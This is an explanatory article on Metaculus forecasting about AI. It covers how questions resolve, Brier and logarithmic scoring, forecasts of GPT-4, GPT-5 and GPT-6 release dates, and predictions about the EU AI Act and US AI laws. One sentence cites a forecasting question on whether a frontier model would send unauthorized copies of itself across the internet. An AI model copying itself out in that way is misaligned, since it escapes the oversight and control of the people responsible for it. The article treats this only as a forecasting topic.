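# Metaculus questions on AI model releases, benchmarks, companies and laws

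## How Metaculus asks and scores questions about AI

Metaculus is a forecasting website started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Its users give probabilities for future events, and the site combines these into one crowd forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. By 2026 it had gathered more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions over twelve years, according to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Anyone can sign up, and nobody stakes money, so Metaculus insists in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market like Kalshi or Polymarket, where people buy shares in an outcome. Its forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and, in tournaments, cash.

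AI is one of the main subjects on Metaculus. The site's best-known AI question is about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but hundreds of smaller ones are about events expected within months or a few years, such as a model's release, a benchmark score, a price cut, or a vote on a law. Because these questions resolve quickly, outsiders can check the crowd's record on them.

### Questions and how they resolve

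Metaculus staff write many of the questions, and any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Every question has resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding its outcome and which override the question's background text. Administrators normally apply these rules. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a "resolution council", a person or panel that decides the outcome.

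Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't provide for them. Before it added annulment in April 2023, it resolved both kinds of question as ambiguous. Neither result counts towards anyone's score. For example, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) had 37 forecasters and a crowd median of 21 August 2022, but their forecasts weren't scored because the question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2023.

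The simplest questions are yes-or-no, and the forecaster gives one probability. In *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023), Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would cut its GPT-4 price for software developers by at least two thirds before 2024.

For questions about dates or numbers, the forecaster draws a curve over a range of possible answers, making it higher where the answer seems likelier. If the range is open at either end, forecasters can also put some probability on answers beyond it. Metaculus reports the curve's median and its 25th and 75th percentiles, which mark the middle half of the forecast. *When will OpenAI make the GPT-4 model available for free ChatGPT users?* (TNTOutburst, 2023) is a question of this type by an ordinary user.

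A question group puts several related questions on one page. In 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, Metaculus asked whether the signatures of five technology leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would be on it at the end of May. Forecasters gave a separate yes-or-no forecast for each leader, and none of the five signed. Each question in a group is resolved and scored separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%, as they must in a multiple-choice question, where exactly one option can come true.

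### How many opinions become one number

People who quote a Metaculus forecast usually mean the community prediction. Metaculus takes each participant's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, gives the newer ones more weight and calculates the median. One extreme forecast barely changes the median, and the weighting lets the community prediction move when many people change their minds.

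The community prediction can still swing sharply when a question has few participants. In Metaculus's own example, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins at 20% and it drops to 60%. Bailey then withdraws and it falls to 50%, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their forecast. This matters for AI questions because many have drawn only a few dozen forecasters. The question on GPT-4's price, for example, had 31.

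Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. The community prediction excludes bots by default. To remove stale forecasts, Metaculus now automatically withdraws each one once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster reaffirms it or has changed that setting. Older analyses often use a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, which also weighted forecasters by their past accuracy. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

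### Where the AI questions came from

Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus reviewed the site's resolved AI questions and found 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 on dates or numbers. The subjects ranged from AI capabilities and hardware to laboratory funding, company strategy, export bans and AI laws. Questions about benchmarks are common. Metaculus' *Will GPT-4 exhibit a capability jump for Leetcode questions before 2024?* (2023) concerned Leetcode, a website of programming exercises. Other questions have covered accuracy on the APPS programming problems, scores on the GPQA Diamond science test, and the release dates of models trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power.

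Many of these questions began with curious individual users, while others came in batches. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress. It later paid the consultancy Arb Research for a much longer list, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), and Metaculus credits Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin with the research. Will Aldred turned part of that list into questions for the site, and Metaculus announced the resulting Future of AI series around March 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The series covers frontier models, laboratories' safety teams and the European Union's AI Act, among other things. One question with the series' tag, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, had already opened in October 2023. In it, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked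 whether the law would cover the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

The Arb list includes questions that could not easily be put on Metaculus. It gives each question one to three stars for importance and marks the three-star ones by the kind of work they call for. Some are listed as suitable for a forecasting tournament, such as the number of arithmetic operations in the largest training run by a given year. Others are listed as too hard to resolve, including how likely the first model with ten times GPT-4's compute would be to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. The list calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary" and notes that Metaculus could take fewer of the questions than its rival Manifold because it insists on explicit and rigorous wording. It also says the earlier Metaculus tournament had only "bounded success", and recommends Manifold if there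 is room for just one platform. Metaculus questions therefore tend to be about things that people can look up afterwards, and some of the questions that safety researchers care about most are missing.

### The scores

For yes-or-no questions, outside analysts mostly use the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. Across all topics, the community prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, and the more elaborate Metaculus prediction scored 0.107.

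Metaculus ranks its own forecasters with scores built on logarithms. The baseline score for a yes-or-no question, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Saying 80% earns 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong.

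Both scores are "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best result on average by stating an honest belief. They differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives a 99% probability and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.980 and a baseline score of −564. At 99.9%, the Brier score is nearly the same, 0.998, but the baseline score drops to −897. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores for this reason, since it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events. It accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so −897 is the lowest possible baseline score on a yes-or-no question.

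On a date or number question, the baseline score depends on how high the forecaster's curve was at the true answer, compared with a flat curve that treats every answer in the range as equally likely. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, uses the whole curve. For any date in the range, the curve implies a probability that the event will have happened by then. Each of these probabilities is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and CRPS is the average of those scores over the range. A forecaster who puts all the probability on a single date and misses by a tenth of the range gets a CRPS of 0.1. The question's writer chooses the range, and the same error in months produces a lower score when the range is wider.

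The peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score (the natural logarithm of p) and the others' average log score, so all participants' scores sum to zero. The community prediction usually scores above zero because it is a median, which is less noisy than most individual forecasts.

### GPT-4 in 2023: 99.9% and 17 points

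The answer to Metaculus' question *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* was Yes. The crowd of 151 forecasters stood at 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus allows. A correct forecast of 99.9% is worth 99.9 points for as long as it stands, yet the crowd's baseline score was 17.0.

The calendar accounts for most of the difference. Under the rules in the current *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus averages a score over the whole time from a question's opening to its *scheduled* close. If the question resolves early, all the remaining time counts as zero. The GPT-4 question belonged to Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), a set of 50 questions about the coming year that it ran with the blogger Scott Alexander. A sister question from that contest, Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), opened on 22 December 2022 with a scheduled close on 31 December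 2023, a span of 374 days. If the GPT-4 question had the same dates, which seems likely but is an inference, it was live for only 82 of them, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The ceiling is then

99.9 × 82 / 374 ≈ 21.9

So even someone who forecast 99.9% from the first minute would have scored about 22 points. Of the 83 points that the crowd seems to have lost, 78 were due to timing. The other five or so reflect the crowd's earlier doubt. A steady forecast of about 86% over those 82 days would also have scored 17.0.

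Metaculus' *Will OpenAI limit interactions with GPT-4 on ChatGPT due to model misbehavior* (2023) stayed open for its full term, from 15 March to the end of May. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, the answer was No, and the crowd's baseline score was 87.7.

Without the zeros, forecasters could game the system. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Suppose the score covered only the time until the question resolved. Alex would then earn 36 points on average by forecasting honestly, but 68 by saying 99% this week and 5% afterwards, because if he were fired this week, the 99% forecast would determine his whole score. With the zeros, he averages 56 points by forecasting honestly and 48 by exaggerating. However, the zeros also make baseline scores from different questions hard to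 compare. On questions about whether something will happen before a given date, which are common for AI releases, a crowd that rightly expects a quick Yes can finish with fewer points than one that rightly expects nothing to happen.

### Why a forecast needs its date

The 99.9% in the GPT-4 example is simply the last forecast before the question closed, and by then there may be very little left to predict. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) shows how far such a figure can mislead. The event in question was a politician in a G20 country blaming a defeat on a deepfake before 2025. The crowd finished at 1%, and the answer was No. Its baseline score, though, was −51.7, which is what a forecaster would get for saying 65% Yes from start to finish. For much of the nineteen months the crowd had leaned the wrong way, and it came round as time ran out. (Its peer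 score was +29.6, so the typical participant did worse still.)

Date questions have the same problem in another form. Each day that passes without the event rules out one more date, so the forecast has to move later even if nobody learns anything else. On TNTOutburst's question, the crowd's last median was 10 June 2024, less than four weeks after the actual date of 16 May 2024. That small gap is less impressive given that the question had been open since March 2023. The last forecast doesn't always make the crowd look accurate, either. The crowd gave the GPT-4 price cut only a 43% chance, and OpenAI made it in November 2023.

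A forecast is evidence of foresight only if it is dated, and the evidence is stronger the longer the date is before the outcome. Metaculus measures this with its "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one set time, usually when the community prediction first becomes visible. For the price-cut question, that was 10 June 2023, two days after the question opened.

Once the day is fixed, one can sort forecasts into hits and misses. A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a hit if the crowd gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance, and a miss if it gave less. A forecast on a date or number question is a hit if the outcome fell within the middle half of the crowd's forecast on that day.

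In the second test, the middle half holds half of the probability, with a quarter before it and a quarter after. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 25% chances come true a quarter of the time, will therefore miss on half of all date questions. Someone who hit every time would be making the range too wide. A short run of misses proves little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three hits or fewer on ten unrelated questions about 17% of the time. The direction of the misses can be more informative. A calibrated crowd should see about as many events arrive before its middle half as after it, so if nearly all the misses fall on one side, the crowd probably expected events too early or too late. Even then, the questions have to be reasonably independent, since a single delay can cause misses on three date questions about the same model.

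## Forecasts of when GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 would be released

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and launched GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September 2026. Well before each release, Metaculus users forecast dates that were too early for GPT-4, slightly too early for GPT-5, and much too late for GPT-6.

| Model | When the forecast stood | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Error of the median |
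|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 September 2021 | 37 | 21 August 2022 | – | 205 days too early |
| GPT-5 | 22 December 2024 or before | 996 | 5 July 2025 | 1 May to 30 September 2025 | 33 days too early |
| GPT-5 | Last forecast | 1,229 | 14 August 2025 | 30 July to 12 September 2025 | 7 days too late |
| GPT-6 | September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 245 days too late |
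| GPT-6 | October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 187 days too late |
| GPT-6 | November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | 266 days too late |

### GPT-4: three questions without a score

The GPT-4 forecast is the oldest in the table and the easiest to interpret, because forecasters could not update it as the release approached. Barnett opened the question in June 2021, and it closed that September. At the close, the median forecaster expected to wait about twelve months for the release, but it took more than eighteen.

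Metaculus never scored these forecasts because it resolved the question as ambiguous on 1 January 2023. The most likely reason is the wording, since it was clear by then that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. The question began "If GPT-4 is created", and because it ended on the first day of a new year, its dates probably ran only to the end of 2022. If so, the condition failed when the year ended without GPT-4, and there was no date to enter.

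If so, the rule made the crowd look more accurate than it was. A question of this kind counts only if the model is released in time, so forecasters who expect a release too soon aren't penalized. Anyone who put most of their probability on 2023 also got no credit.

Two questions about the size of GPT-4 also resolved as ambiguous. One, Metaculus' *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, was about its parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI never published the figure. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that a Polymarket contract on the same number had the same problem within weeks of the release. Seventy people forecast on the Metaculus question, and their last median was 1,765 billion.

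The middle half of that forecast ran from 1,678 to 1,849 billion, about 5% either side of the median, which is a very narrow range for a number the company was keeping secret. A rumour outside the company put it at 1.8 trillion. That figure appears, for example, in a list of things "I know/heard" that a user compiled for Manifold's *Which LLM has more parameters?* (2025). The forecasters had most likely heard the same rumour, so their agreement with it is no evidence that it was right or that they had worked anything out themselves.

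The other question was about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Barnett (2022), in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, asked for an estimate in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations). The median forecast from 24 forecasters was 3.89 billion petaFLOP, or 3.89 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI again published no figure, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 1 January 2025.

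Yet *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022) asked about the same quantity, and Metaculus had already resolved it in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. No official number was available, so this must have been an outside estimate. Presumably Tamay's rules allowed for one and Barnett's did not.

The 43 forecasters on Tamay's question had a median of 1.3 × 10²⁵, which was below that estimate by a factor of 1.6. The median on Barnett's question was low by a factor of 5.4, even though the question stayed open for fourteen months after Metaculus had put 2.1 × 10²⁵ on its own site. Most of its 24 participants probably forecast once after it opened in November 2022 and never updated. The median in 2025 would then still mainly reflect what people thought before GPT-4 was released.

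### GPT-5: a good forecast from late 2024

The day after GPT-4 came out, the user H559 opened the question that became Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023).

Forecasters had little information at first. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and Astral Codex Ten reported that the forecast on Manifold, which uses play money, dropped as a result. On another platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the final crowd forecast gave a 2% chance that GPT-5 would be released to the public in 2023. It was not, though this was easy to predict by the end of the year. Forecasters later expected GPT-5 too soon. In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave a 62% chance that it would be out before March 2025.

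Metaculus did better. By 22 December 2024 at the latest, its community prediction for GPT-5 had a median of 5 July 2025 and an interquartile range of 1 May to 30 September. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August, within that range and about a month after the median. This was the best of the release-date forecasts, and it was made at least seven and a half months ahead. However, the range was five months wide, and one accurate forecast is weak evidence of skill.

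The last forecast, with a median of 14 August, was closer still but is much weaker evidence. Some of the improvement came simply from time passing. By 30 July 2025, the dates to which the December forecast gave about 57% of its probability had passed. Scaling up the remaining 43% across later dates would have put the median in October or early November. The crowd's median was in mid-August, so it had also responded to news. Manifold's traders had too. In July 2025 they gave a 24% chance of a release before August and a 75% chance of one before September, which puts about half the probability in August.

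That last Metaculus curve also had a flaw. Its 25th percentile was 30 July, which had already passed when OpenAI made the announcement. A quarter of the probability was therefore on dates already known to be wrong, presumably because some participants had not updated their forecasts for a while.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) adds little to this. Its 393 forecasters gave a final probability of 99.9%, but the question resolved on 8 August, a day after the announcement.

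### Why the GPT-5 crowd scored 59.2 and 7.0

On H559's question, Metaculus gave the community prediction a peer score of 59.2 and a baseline score of 7.0. The community prediction therefore did far better than the typical participant, but only a little better than a flat curve over the possible dates.

The typical participant therefore did much worse than a flat curve, which can easily happen on a date question. Someone who drew a narrow peak over the middle of 2024 and never updated it gave 7 August 2025 almost no probability, and a logarithmic score penalizes that heavily. The crowd's median forecast is less affected by such errors, which is why its peer score was large. When forecasters agree, the median has little advantage over them. On the question of whether OpenAI would release GPT-4 in 2023, its peer score was just 2.1.

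The low baseline score is partly a matter of timing. The question's schedule ran for 1,156 days and it was live for 876 of them, so about a quarter of the score was zero by rule. Over the days that counted, the crowd averaged about

7.0 × 1156 / 876 ≈ 9.2

This is still low for a crowd that had such a good forecast in December 2024. It then gave a 25% chance to the 87 days between 5 July and 30 September, or about 0.29% a day, while a flat curve from the question's opening to May 2026 gives each day about 0.09%. The crowd's curve was therefore already about three times as high as the flat one near the true date, and it rose much higher in the final weeks. The crowd must have scored well from December 2024 on. For its average to be as low as 9.2, it probably did no better than a flat curve over the first 21 months, and may have done slightly worse.

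Metaculus' related question *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) fits this reading. It opened a year later, in March 2024, so it left out the earliest and least informed period. Its crowd had a higher baseline score, 11.6, and a lower peer score, 47.0. The comparison is only rough because the two questions covered different ranges of dates.

### GPT-6: too late, with 17 forecasters

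*When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened two weeks after the GPT-5 announcement and had 17 forecasters by November 2025, compared with 1,229 for the GPT-5 question.

OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The median forecast in October 2025 implied 19 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6, so the crowd expected the pace to pick up, but GPT-6 took 13 months. Its launch on 3 September 2026 came before the middle half of the forecast range in all three monthly snapshots, by 23 days in the closest case. These count as one miss, because mostly the same people were answering the same question each time. The miss is not shocking, since a quarter of outcomes should come that early.

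The snapshots also show that a small crowd's median can be unstable. In September, the list of related questions beside H559's GPT-5 question gave a median of 6 May 2027 for GPT-6. A month later, with one more forecaster, the median was 58 days earlier, and after another month and another forecaster it had moved 79 days later. Perhaps some participants had good reasons to change their minds, but in a crowd this small, such shifts don't need news to explain them. A journalist who quoted the October median would have reported a noticeably earlier date than one who quoted November's, probably based on the same information.

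By the summer of 2026, bettors had a much better idea of when GPT-6 would be released. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) reported that prediction markets in July put the chance of a release by 30 September at about 78%. On 7 August OpenAI said it had slowed the release over cybersecurity risks, and by 19 August the chance on Polymarket was about 72%. Like the last GPT-5 forecasts, these were made when the release was close and OpenAI was already talking about the model, so they don't show that markets would have been more accurate than Metaculus a year earlier.

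### The name on the model

All of these questions depend on how OpenAI names its models. A forecaster can judge the pace of research correctly and still get the release date wrong because OpenAI gives its next major model a different name or saves the number for a later one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's frontier model before GPT-6 Astra was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had named that model GPT-6, exmateriae's question would have resolved earlier with no change in the technology.

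Question writers have dealt in several ways with the possibility that a model would be released under a different name. For GPT-5, the RAND Forecasting Initiative accepted a model under another name if it was the true successor to GPT-4, but ruled out an update such as GPT-4.5. Manifold noted that Altman himself was unsure whether OpenAI would use the name GPT-5, and accepted a different name only if the company made clear that this was the model everyone had been waiting for. Polymarket's *GPT-6 released by…?* allowed "ChatGPT-6o" but not GPT-5.5. All of these rules require someone to judge what counts as a successor, which is easier after the launch than before it.

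For a few weeks in 2026 the doubt about the name had a price. OpenAI had disclosed on 1 August that its next major model was Astra, without saying what it would be called on release. In the middle of that month, traders on Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) gave Astra a 40% chance of reaching the public by 15 September. A separate Polymarket contract on GPT-6, with the same deadline, stood at 21%. If Astra was the only model that could have become GPT-6 in time, the traders were putting the chance that it would count at

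21 / 40 ≈ 53%

Both markets were thin, and the GPT-6 contract had a wide gap between buying and selling prices, so the exact figure means little. Still, traders seem to have given the name roughly even odds less than three weeks before OpenAI settled it. A Metaculus forecaster in 2025 faced the same uncertainty with much less information, and a single curve over dates cannot separate doubt about engineering from doubt about branding.

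### Which day counts as the release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 3 September it gave the model to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The first customers were businesses using OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, as the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported, and subscribers on expensive plans were annoyed that these businesses got access before them. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that Business and Pro customers began to get access a day later. *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that all Plus subscribers also had access by the morning of 5 September, Beijing time, when it was still 4 September in California.

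The release date in this sequence depends on the question's rules. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st* required commercial access for "at least some users", which the launch on 3 September would have met, though only after the deadline. Polymarket's rules excluded any private access, so the restricted first day would not have counted. If the question were about the *announcement*, as H559 worded the one on GPT-5, 3 September would count, and arguably so would 1 August, when OpenAI first described Astra in public.

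Which day counts as the release hardly matters for exmateriae's question, because every candidate day falls before 26 September 2026, the earliest start of the middle half in the three snapshots. A staged launch is a bigger problem for a yes-or-no question whose deadline falls between stages, or for a date forecast made close to the event, when the range may be only a few weeks wide.

OpenAI announced GPT-5 and opened it to the public at the same time, but forecasters could not be sure of that beforehand. The last Metaculus median for public availability was 12 August, two days before the last median for the announcement, although OpenAI could hardly have made GPT-5 public without announcing it. Each forecast was reasonable on its own, but the 113 people on one question and the 1,229 on the other had no mechanism for making their answers agree. Subtracting one median from the other therefore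 gave no useful estimate of the gap between announcement and public availability.

The last stage of a release can come much later than the first. Free ChatGPT users had to wait until May 2024 for GPT-4, fourteen months after its release. Metaculus resolved TNTOutburst's question about this on 13 May, the day OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a new version of GPT-4 that it planned to offer to free users too. Metaculus evidently counted GPT-4o as GPT-4, but it entered 16 May as the answer and used that date for scoring.

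## Forecasts of AI laws and of events at AI companies

Laws are difficult to forecast for the same reason as staged launches, because a law goes through several votes and any of them could count as "passing". For the European Union's AI Act, question writers chose at least three different steps, with dates from June 2023 to July 2024.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to settle their own positions, agree on a common text and approve it. The last step was publication in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

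Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) was only about Parliament's opening position in the talks. The question was open from 3 to 16 June 2023, its 33 forecasters finished at 62%, and the answer was Yes. Parliament had already scheduled the vote for the week of 14 June, and on that day it endorsed the mandate by 499 to 28. The crowd's baseline score of 36.6 is about what a constant forecast of 64% would earn, so the crowd was right but rather underconfident about a scheduled vote.

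*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) was the main question. It opened on 21 December 2021, when the Act was an eight-month-old proposal, and drew 55 forecasters. Their last median was 30 May 2024, nine days after the correct answer of 21 May, when the Council gave its final approval. That accuracy is not impressive, because Parliament had approved the final text in March and little was left to forecast except the date of the Council's vote.

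Before the deal, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament who worked on the Act, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that there was "a 50-50 chance" of passing it before the European elections of June 2024. That puts his median date for passage in early June. The Council voted sixteen days before the polls opened.

The rival site Good Judgment Open (2023) asked whether the EU AI Act would be published in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The final crowd forecast, from 40 forecasters, was 16%. The Council approved the Act four days before the deadline, but the question resolved as No because the Act was not published until 12 July.

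Metaculus used the publication date for the question by RyanBeck and colleagues on whether the Act would cover foundation models. It resolved as Yes on 12 July 2024, when the 92 forecasters put the probability at 99%. The outcome had been in doubt in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models. But negotiators agreed on 9 December to keep rules for what the Act calls "general-purpose AI models", and the question stayed open for another 216 of its 276 days. A forecaster who had no idea of the answer in October could therefore have read the news in December and given a nearly certain forecast for more than three quarters of the time the question was open.

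A more informative forecast was about how a company would respond to the Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply. That week Metaculus opened *Will OpenAI's ChatGPT be generally available in the European Union* (2023), a question about availability on 30 June 2024. The crowd of 143 forecasters ended at 99%, and ChatGPT was still available on that date. The baseline score is more useful here than the last forecast because the question ran its full term. The score was 93.1, which corresponds to a steady 95% over thirteen months, so the crowd had dismissed the threat early on.

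### American laws before 2026

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* resolved as No after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the copy of the rules in *Will California Senate Bill 1047* on Manifold, the question would resolve as Yes only if the legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it before 1 October. A California bill also becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time, so SB 1047 could have been "enacted", the word used in the title, without meeting these rules.

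After the veto, Manifold's traders gave California a 47% chance of passing an AI safety bill in 2025. Governor Newsom signed one, SB 53, in September 2025.

Metaculus lists similar questions and their current forecasts beside each question, so forecasts on several federal questions can be followed over a year. The October 2024 figures below were listed beside will_aldred and Lawrence's *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*. The August 2025 figures were listed beside Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), a question about one of the site's own forecasts. The October 2025 figures were listed beside the two AI Act questions by PhilippSchoenegger and RyanBeck and colleagues.

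| Event in the United States | October 2024 | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 | – | 5% | 1–2% |
| Law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2026 | 54% | – | 10% |
| Law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030 | 83% | – | – |
| Mandatory safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | – | 35% | 25% |
| Open-source AI regulated more tightly than closed-source AI before 2028 | 28% | 70% | 72% |

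The Metaculus crowd correctly expected no federal bill on AI regulation in 2025, though by October this was easy to predict. On a similar question, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 1% in early December. Both sites had to decide whether to count the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025 and bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* describes it as a law about publishing such images rather than about AI systems. Metaculus evidently didn't count it either, since its question was still open at 5% three months after the Act became law.

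The cybersecurity forecasts are harder to compare, because the 83% from October 2024 and the 10% from October 2025 are for deadlines four years apart. On the question about 2026, the forecast probability of such a law fell from 54% to 10%. Part of that fall is due to the shorter time left, and part is presumably due to the change of government, since Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024 and promised lighter regulation.

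The two October 2024 forecasts also imply something about the years after 2025. The crowd put 29% on a law arriving between 2026 and 2029. If 2025 ended without one, the chance of getting one in those four years would be

(83 − 54) / (100 − 54) ≈ 63%

Someone who kept that view and accepted the 10% a year later would have put the chance of a law before 2030 at 10% + 90% × 63%, or about 67%. The lower forecast for 2025 should therefore have lowered the longer forecast too, but not to anywhere near 10%.

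The 2024 numbers look odd in another way. A 54% chance in fifteen months is about 46% a year, while 63% over four years is only 22% a year. The crowd apparently expected a burst of legislation before the end of 2025 and a much slower pace afterwards, and I can think of no strong reason for that.

 A likelier explanation is that different people answered the two questions, and only 44 had answered the one about 2030.

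The October 2025 forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Forecasters gave a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models a 10% chance but a federal bill on AI regulation only 1 to 2%, even though the first sounds like an example of the second. Both forecasts can be right only if the requirement was likely to pass as part of a larger bill, such as the annual defence act. The forecast on open-source AI is even harder to explain, since it rose from 28% to 72% while the chances of other federal rules were falling. Perhaps forecasters were thinking of restrictions on Chinese open models.

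### A federal safety requirement in 2026

The most popular of these questions is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which had 820 forecasters and a community prediction of 21% by about late July 2026. It is part of the 2026 contest that Metaculus runs with Astral Codex Ten. Contest rankings depend on the forecasts that stood on 17 January, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, so contestants had to forecast almost a year ahead.

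Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces the criteria. The question resolves Yes only if a federal law or executive order enacted during 2026 places a new "AI safety requirement" on anyone in the private sector who builds or deploys AI models. The requirement must be meant to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or misuse. Risk assessments, safety evaluations, incident reports and limits on deployment qualify, but only if they apply because of how capable or general-purpose a model is. A rule for one kind of application, such as chatbots for children, doesn't count.

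President Biden's 2023 executive order is roughly the kind of measure that would resolve the question as Yes. According to NOTUS, it required developers of the most powerful models to share information with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Something similar seemed possible for a few weeks in 2026. Manifold's traders had put the probability at 37% in January, though hardly anyone had traded. In May, after a report that the White House was studying a system for vetting new models before release, one trader noted that the price had risen by 12 points to 31%. It was later at 26%.

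Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. The White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026) directs federal agencies to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" and to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order has the right form and date, but its new duties fall on agencies. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Its criminal section only directs prosecutors to give priority to existing laws.

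A source told Axios that some people involved wanted the executive order to make testing mandatory, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped to keep it voluntary (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Even if testing had been mandatory, Metaculus users might have argued over whether the order met the question's criteria, because its threshold depends on a model's *cyber* capabilities, while the criteria call for a requirement based on the model's *general* capability level.

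On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a safety accord with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they committed themselves to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' commitments are close to the examples in the criteria, but the accord is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026) and is neither a statute nor an executive order.

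Trump signed an executive order the same day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order contained no safety requirement, and the safety commitments made that day weren't law, but a forecaster who only skimmed the headlines could have expected a Yes.

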